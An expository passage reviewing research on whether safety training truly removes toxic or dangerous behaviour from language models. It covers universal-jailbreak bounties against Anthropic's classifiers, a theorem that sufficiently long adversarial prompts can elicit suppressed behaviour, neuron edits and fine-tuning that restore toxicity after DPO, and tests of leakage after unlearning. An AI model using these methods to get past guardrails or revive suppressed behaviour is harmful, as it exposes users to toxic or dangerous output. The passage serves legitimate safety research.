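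The evidence for better protection is weaker. At the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 vulnerabilities, so finding only one doesn't show that the last system is safer. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate. That is stronger evidence that reading the prompt and reply together improves protection, although the researchers also changed the questions and rewards over the same period.

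The results also depend on who is attacking. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Nobody found one for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. That is a respectable result, but people spent longer attacking the 2025 demonstration, where the first complete successes came on the sixth day.

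A guardrail may limit the damage even if people can beat it. To get past the classifiers, attackers often have to make the model write in a disguised form, which makes it less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, one disguise reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. This difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

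*Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests "incorporating classifier signals directly into model sampling processes" as future work. Director did this in 2022. A system that combined the two approaches could steer a reply while a safe next word is available and stop the reply otherwise.

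## Can adversarial prompts bring back behaviour that training suppressed?

Quark's training lowers the probability of unwanted text but never brings it to zero. The KL penalty in the published formula grows without limit as a token's probability approaches zero. Even without that penalty, a softmax gives some probability to every token with a finite logit. Nucleus sampling can exclude an unlikely token, but a prompt that raises the token's probability makes it available for sampling again.

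Quark also deliberately keeps toxic text in the model, tied to the low-reward tokens. In the toxicity experiment, about 200,000 of the million training samples came from the worst fifth of the pool, which included the most toxic text.

### Deleting the reward tokens

Lu and colleagues suggest erasing the low-reward tokens before a public release, but this protects against less than it may seem to. The published toxicity probability of 0.035 comes from text generated under $r_5$, so deleting the other four tokens does not lower it.

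Deleting $r_1$ adds little protection on a company's own servers, because the operator already decides which token precedes the prompt. The deletion matters more when developers publish the weights, but in that case it is probably easy to reverse. The rest of the network still responds to the vector that stood for $r_1$, so someone with the weights could train a replacement. Lu and colleagues compare reward tokens to learned prompts, which developers tune for a task.

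They describe Quark as a way to encourage good behaviour, "not as a tool that guarantees safety". Their own results show why.

### How a small risk adds up

After Quark's training, 3.5% of prompts still produced at least one toxic continuation in 25. If all prompts carry the same risk and the draws are independent, the risk per output is

$$p = 1 - (1 - 0.035)^{1/25} \approx 0.00142$$

or about 0.14%. The chance of at least one toxic output in 1,000 is then

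$$1 - (1 - 0.00142)^{1000} \approx 0.76$$

Real prompts differ, and the effect of this depends on where the 1,000 outputs come from. Each row below is consistent with the published 3.5%:

| Prompts that carry the risk | Risk per output for those prompts | 1,000 outputs from one random prompt | One output from each of 1,000 random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.14% | 76% | 76% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 10% | 82% |
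| 4% | 8.0% | 4% | 96% |

The last two columns give the chance of at least one toxic output. Uneven risk makes it less likely that a randomly chosen prompt ever fails, but more likely that something fails across many prompts. Uneven risk helps attackers because they don't choose prompts at random. In the last row, one prompt in 25 is risky, and anyone who finds one gets toxic text about once in 13 attempts. The published averages don't show which row is closest to Quark, so the 76% is only a reference point.

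Risk varies widely between prompts in newer models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely individual prompts were to get dangerous chemical or biological information from several Claude models. Many prompts had a small chance of doing so, often below 1%, and much of the total risk came from the few prompts with the highest chances.

As they tried more prompts, the success rate of the worst one rose predictably. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts succeeds once in a million attempts and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the success rate has then shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Their method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in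 60.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A language model had written all the prompts in advance, so these forecasts don't cover attackers who learn from their failures.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies similar statistics to 7,725 prompts (309 requests with 25 paraphrases each). It uses 30% of the prompts to predict the risk in the rest. For example, if one prompt in 1,000 exceeds some level of risk, then 1,000 new prompts will include at least one such prompt 63% of the time. A developer can therefore estimate how often ordinary use will produce a failure, even if testing has produced none.

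### A theorem about long prompts

An attacker can also write a new prompt that makes the unwanted behaviour more likely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions such a prompt always exists. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved one $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1 - \alpha) P_+$$

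Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before the model has read any prompt. A prompt $s$ changes the weights by Bayes' rule, so the odds of the bad component become

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

A prompt that the bad component would be much more likely to write than the good one therefore shifts the model towards bad behaviour.

The theorem makes two further assumptions. First, the bad component behaves badly after every possible prompt. Second, the two components remain distinguishable however long the text gets, meaning that when the bad component generates the text, each new sentence raises the logarithm of $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$ by more than some fixed amount $\beta$ on average.

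Suppose safety training has reduced $\alpha$ to one in a billion and $\beta$ is 5. Each typical bad sentence in the prompt multiplies the odds by $e^5$, or about 148. After four sentences, the bad component has a 33% share of the mixture, and after five it has almost 99%. In general, the theorem guarantees a successful prompt with a length in sentences of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

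where $\epsilon$ is how close the model's average behaviour must come to the bad component's worst guaranteed level, on a scale from −1 to 1. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the example needs 4.9 sentences. Because $\alpha$ appears inside a logarithm, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences.

Other defences also lengthen the adversarial prompt a user needs, without making such a prompt impossible. If the operator generates $n$ replies and shows only the best one, the bound on prompt length grows by $\log n / \beta$. A fixed instruction to behave well, placed before the user's text, raises the bound roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's polite replies count as evidence for the good component, so the user has to write more.

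Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using milder behaviours than toxicity, such as disagreeableness. They couldn't extract a bad component from the model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used its text as the prompt. The fitted theory predicted that three sentences of this text would make the chat model's answers disagreeable, and it took roughly that many.

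Their estimate of $\beta$ was about five times as high for the chat model as for the version without safety training. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer (lower $\alpha$) but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour (higher $\beta$). If $\alpha$ fell from 1% to one in a billion while $\beta$ rose from 1 to 5, the number of sentences needed to reach even odds would fall from 4.6 to 4.1. The evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from two behaviours in one model family.

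### What the theorem assumes

Critics object that the result follows largely from its assumptions. If a model is a mixture that updates by Bayes' rule, and one part of it is always bad, enough evidence for the bad part will predictably bring it out. The abstract can also give the impression that any behaviour with a non-zero probability is open to this attack, which is false without the assumptions.

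If a model ignores its prompt and produces a rude sentence 1% of the time, rudeness has a non-zero probability that no prompt can raise. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because it can't be split into one part that is always rude and another that is distinguishable from it in the required way. The theorem also fails for a model that can recover, for instance by following a page of abuse with a moderator's calm reply.

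Real chat models fall between these cases and the ideal mixture. They respond strongly to the style of a prompt, and Wolf and colleagues found that internal representations in the Llama family cluster by good and bad behaviour. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is a modelling choice and that their result concerns the next sentence, not a long reply. But the prompts they built worked on a real model, so their assumptions are at least a useful approximation for that model.

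Quark's training partly counteracts the updating that the theorem relies on. It pairs $r_5$ with the best-scoring continuations, including any mild continuations of hostile prompts, so the model can learn to give less weight to hostility in the prompt. But hostile prompts rarely appear with $r_5$, so the model may learn this least well for the prompts an attacker would start with.

*Mission Impossible* (2024) proves from different assumptions that attacks can survive preference training. It assumes, among other things, that the model gives meaningful answers about a harmful subject and doesn't respond to every request in the same way. Neither proof shows that a separate classifier that can block replies must fail, since it can block them whatever probability the model gives them.

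### Inside a detoxified model

Researchers can also look for the suppressed behaviour inside the network. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 Medium after training it to be less toxic with DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected text.

Each layer of GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 units called neurons. A neuron activates when the vector that represents the text so far contains a certain pattern. It then adds its own vector, which makes some tokens more likely. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose vectors make swearwords and insults more likely.

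DPO lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text, while barely changing the model's weights. Every component's weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The vectors that promote insults were still there, but their neurons were less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the signals that reached them.

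To check this explanation, Lee and colleagues made an internal change that affected only seven neurons. Toxicity went back up to 0.458, and perplexity stayed at 23.3. The experiment shows that DPO had left the ability to write toxic text intact, but it does not show that a prompt could bring the toxicity back, because the change requires access to the weights.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a later study co-authored by Lee, corrected part of this account. The researchers examined GPT-2 Medium and three newer models with between two and eight billion parameters. They set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their post-DPO activity levels. If less active toxic neurons explained all of DPO's reduction in toxicity, this change alone should have reproduced it.

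| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the drop explained by toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons. Just over half of these shifts reduced toxicity and the rest increased it by less, so toxicity fell overall. Some of the helpful shifts made neurons that oppose toxic text more active. When Yang and colleagues copied only the helpful shifts into the original models, toxicity fell further than under DPO in two models and slightly less in the other two.

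The earlier account was therefore wrong about where the suppression happens, especially in newer models. Its finding that DPO barely changes the original neurons still holds, since their vectors before and after training again had a cosine similarity of 0.99. Deleting a few toxic neurons would not reproduce DPO's effect, because the behaviour doesn't depend on those neurons alone.

Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO's KL term causes these small, scattered changes. Quark also has a KL term and may change the weights in a similar way. It is more likely than DPO to preserve toxic features, because it keeps training the model to write low-reward text under $r_1$.

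### Training that tries to erase toxicity

If suppression leaves the toxic features in place, training could target the features directly. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, propose such a method, called REPO. It attaches a small detector near the end of the network. The detector learns to tell from the model's internal vectors whether each token belongs to a toxic or a harmless continuation. At the same time, the model learns to make those vectors indistinguishable, by minimising

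$$w \, L_{\text{retain}} - (1 - w) \, L_{\text{detect}}$$

The first term is a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the original on harmless text. The second is the detector's error, which the model is trained to increase, and the weight $w$ sets the balance between the two. If the vectors for a toxic and a harmless continuation became identical just before the output layer, the model would give both the same next-token probabilities, so a toxic opening would no longer lead to more toxic text.

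REPO differs from Quark in two relevant ways. It applies its KL penalty only to harmless text, so the penalty doesn't preserve the behaviour that training is meant to remove, whereas Quark applies its penalty to every sample. REPO also trains the model to stop separating toxic from harmless text internally, while Quark's reward tokens work only if the model still separates them.

On the data used for training, REPO reduced GPT-2 Small's toxicity to 0.096, compared with 0.139 for negative preference optimisation and 0.151 for DPO. Sepahvand and colleagues then tried to bring the toxicity back using prompts optimised against each model, changes to its internal activity, and brief further training on either 10 toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones. The harmless examples matter because a developer adapting a model for an ordinary purpose could undo its detoxification by accident.

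According to the paper's abstract, REPO withstood these attacks where existing methods failed. The introduction to the results more cautiously describes its robustness as "competitive". The largest model tested had two billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the method works as well in large chat models.

If erasure leaves a model unable to distinguish insults from harmless text internally, the model may also be worse at moderating comments or explaining why a remark is offensive. The quality measures used, perplexity and word overlap on Wikipedia text, would hardly reflect this.

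### When forgotten facts return

Most recent tests of unlearning concern knowledge, such as facts about a person or the content of news articles. Researchers can check whether the model still gives the right answer, and can compare it with a model trained without the relevant documents. Toxicity is a different problem because there is no single answer to look for, and a model can make an insult from ordinary words.

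Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, argue that most of these tests are too easy because greedy decoding hides the model's less likely answers. They ask the same question $k$ times, score each answer for how much it reveals, and average the highest score:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)\right]$$

On three benchmarks, nearly all existing methods leaked more as $k$ grew. When sampling happens to produce the start of a forgotten answer, which can be a single unlikely token, the model often completes the rest with high confidence.

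One of their examples concerns a Polish bus route whose number changed from 666 to 669. After unlearning, three models gave irrelevant answers under greedy decoding, but each produced 669 in the most revealing of 64 samples. The model trained without the articles did too, perhaps because 669 is close to the old number. A leaked answer is therefore evidence of failed unlearning only if it appears more often than in a model that was never trained on the fact.

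Reisizadeh and colleagues also fit a curve to the growth in leakage:

$$L_k = 1 - (1 - L_1)\,k^{-\gamma}$$

Here $L_k$ is the leakage after $k$ samples, and $\gamma$ (unrelated to Director's gamma) describes how fast it grows. With $L_1$ at 2% and $\gamma$ at 0.1, leakage reaches 40% after 128 samples. If every question had the same independent 2% risk, it would reach 92%. We would expect slower growth when some questions leak easily and others hardly at all, as with the uneven toxicity risks above.

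Their own method, RULE, repeatedly samples answers from the current model during training and adds the most revealing ones to the material the model must forget. On TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, leakage stayed close to zero even with 128 samples. On news articles, RULE beat earlier methods for most values of $k$ but still leaked. Quark samples repeatedly for a similar purpose.

Merchant and Levy ran the same kind of test on TOFU. Their distilled model, which had learned to imitate its own steered output, leaked no more than a model that was never trained on the facts. They present this as a test of adversarial prompting, but leak@k measures leakage across repeated answers to the same question and doesn't test prompts optimised to recover the facts.

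Such success at removing facts is weak evidence that toxicity can be removed. Models learn TOFU's invented facts from a small set of documents late in training. GPT-2 learned toxic language from across its training data, where it is mixed with ordinary language about anger, politics and sex. Removing the toxic language without damaging the rest is probably much harder.

### The missing test of Quark

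Lu and colleagues tested Quark's detoxified model on ordinary web and story prompts. In their main experiments, they did not use adversarial prompts or try to restore the suppressed behaviour through further training. Sepahvand and colleagues did not include Quark in their comparisons, and the two studies of a detoxified model's internals examined DPO instead.

Researchers could start with the 1,199 provocative prompts used in those two studies, because these prompts come from the same collection as Quark's training prompts. They could record how often each prompt produces toxic text, then test whether prompts optimised against the model, or a little further training, raise the rate.

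The results for DPO suggest that much of the toxicity would return, and Quark's training under $r_1$ makes that more likely. But Lee and colleagues trained DPO on a fixed set of examples, while Quark kept correcting the model's latest mistakes. That may have made Quark's suppression harder to reverse with prompts, even if the toxic features are still in the model.
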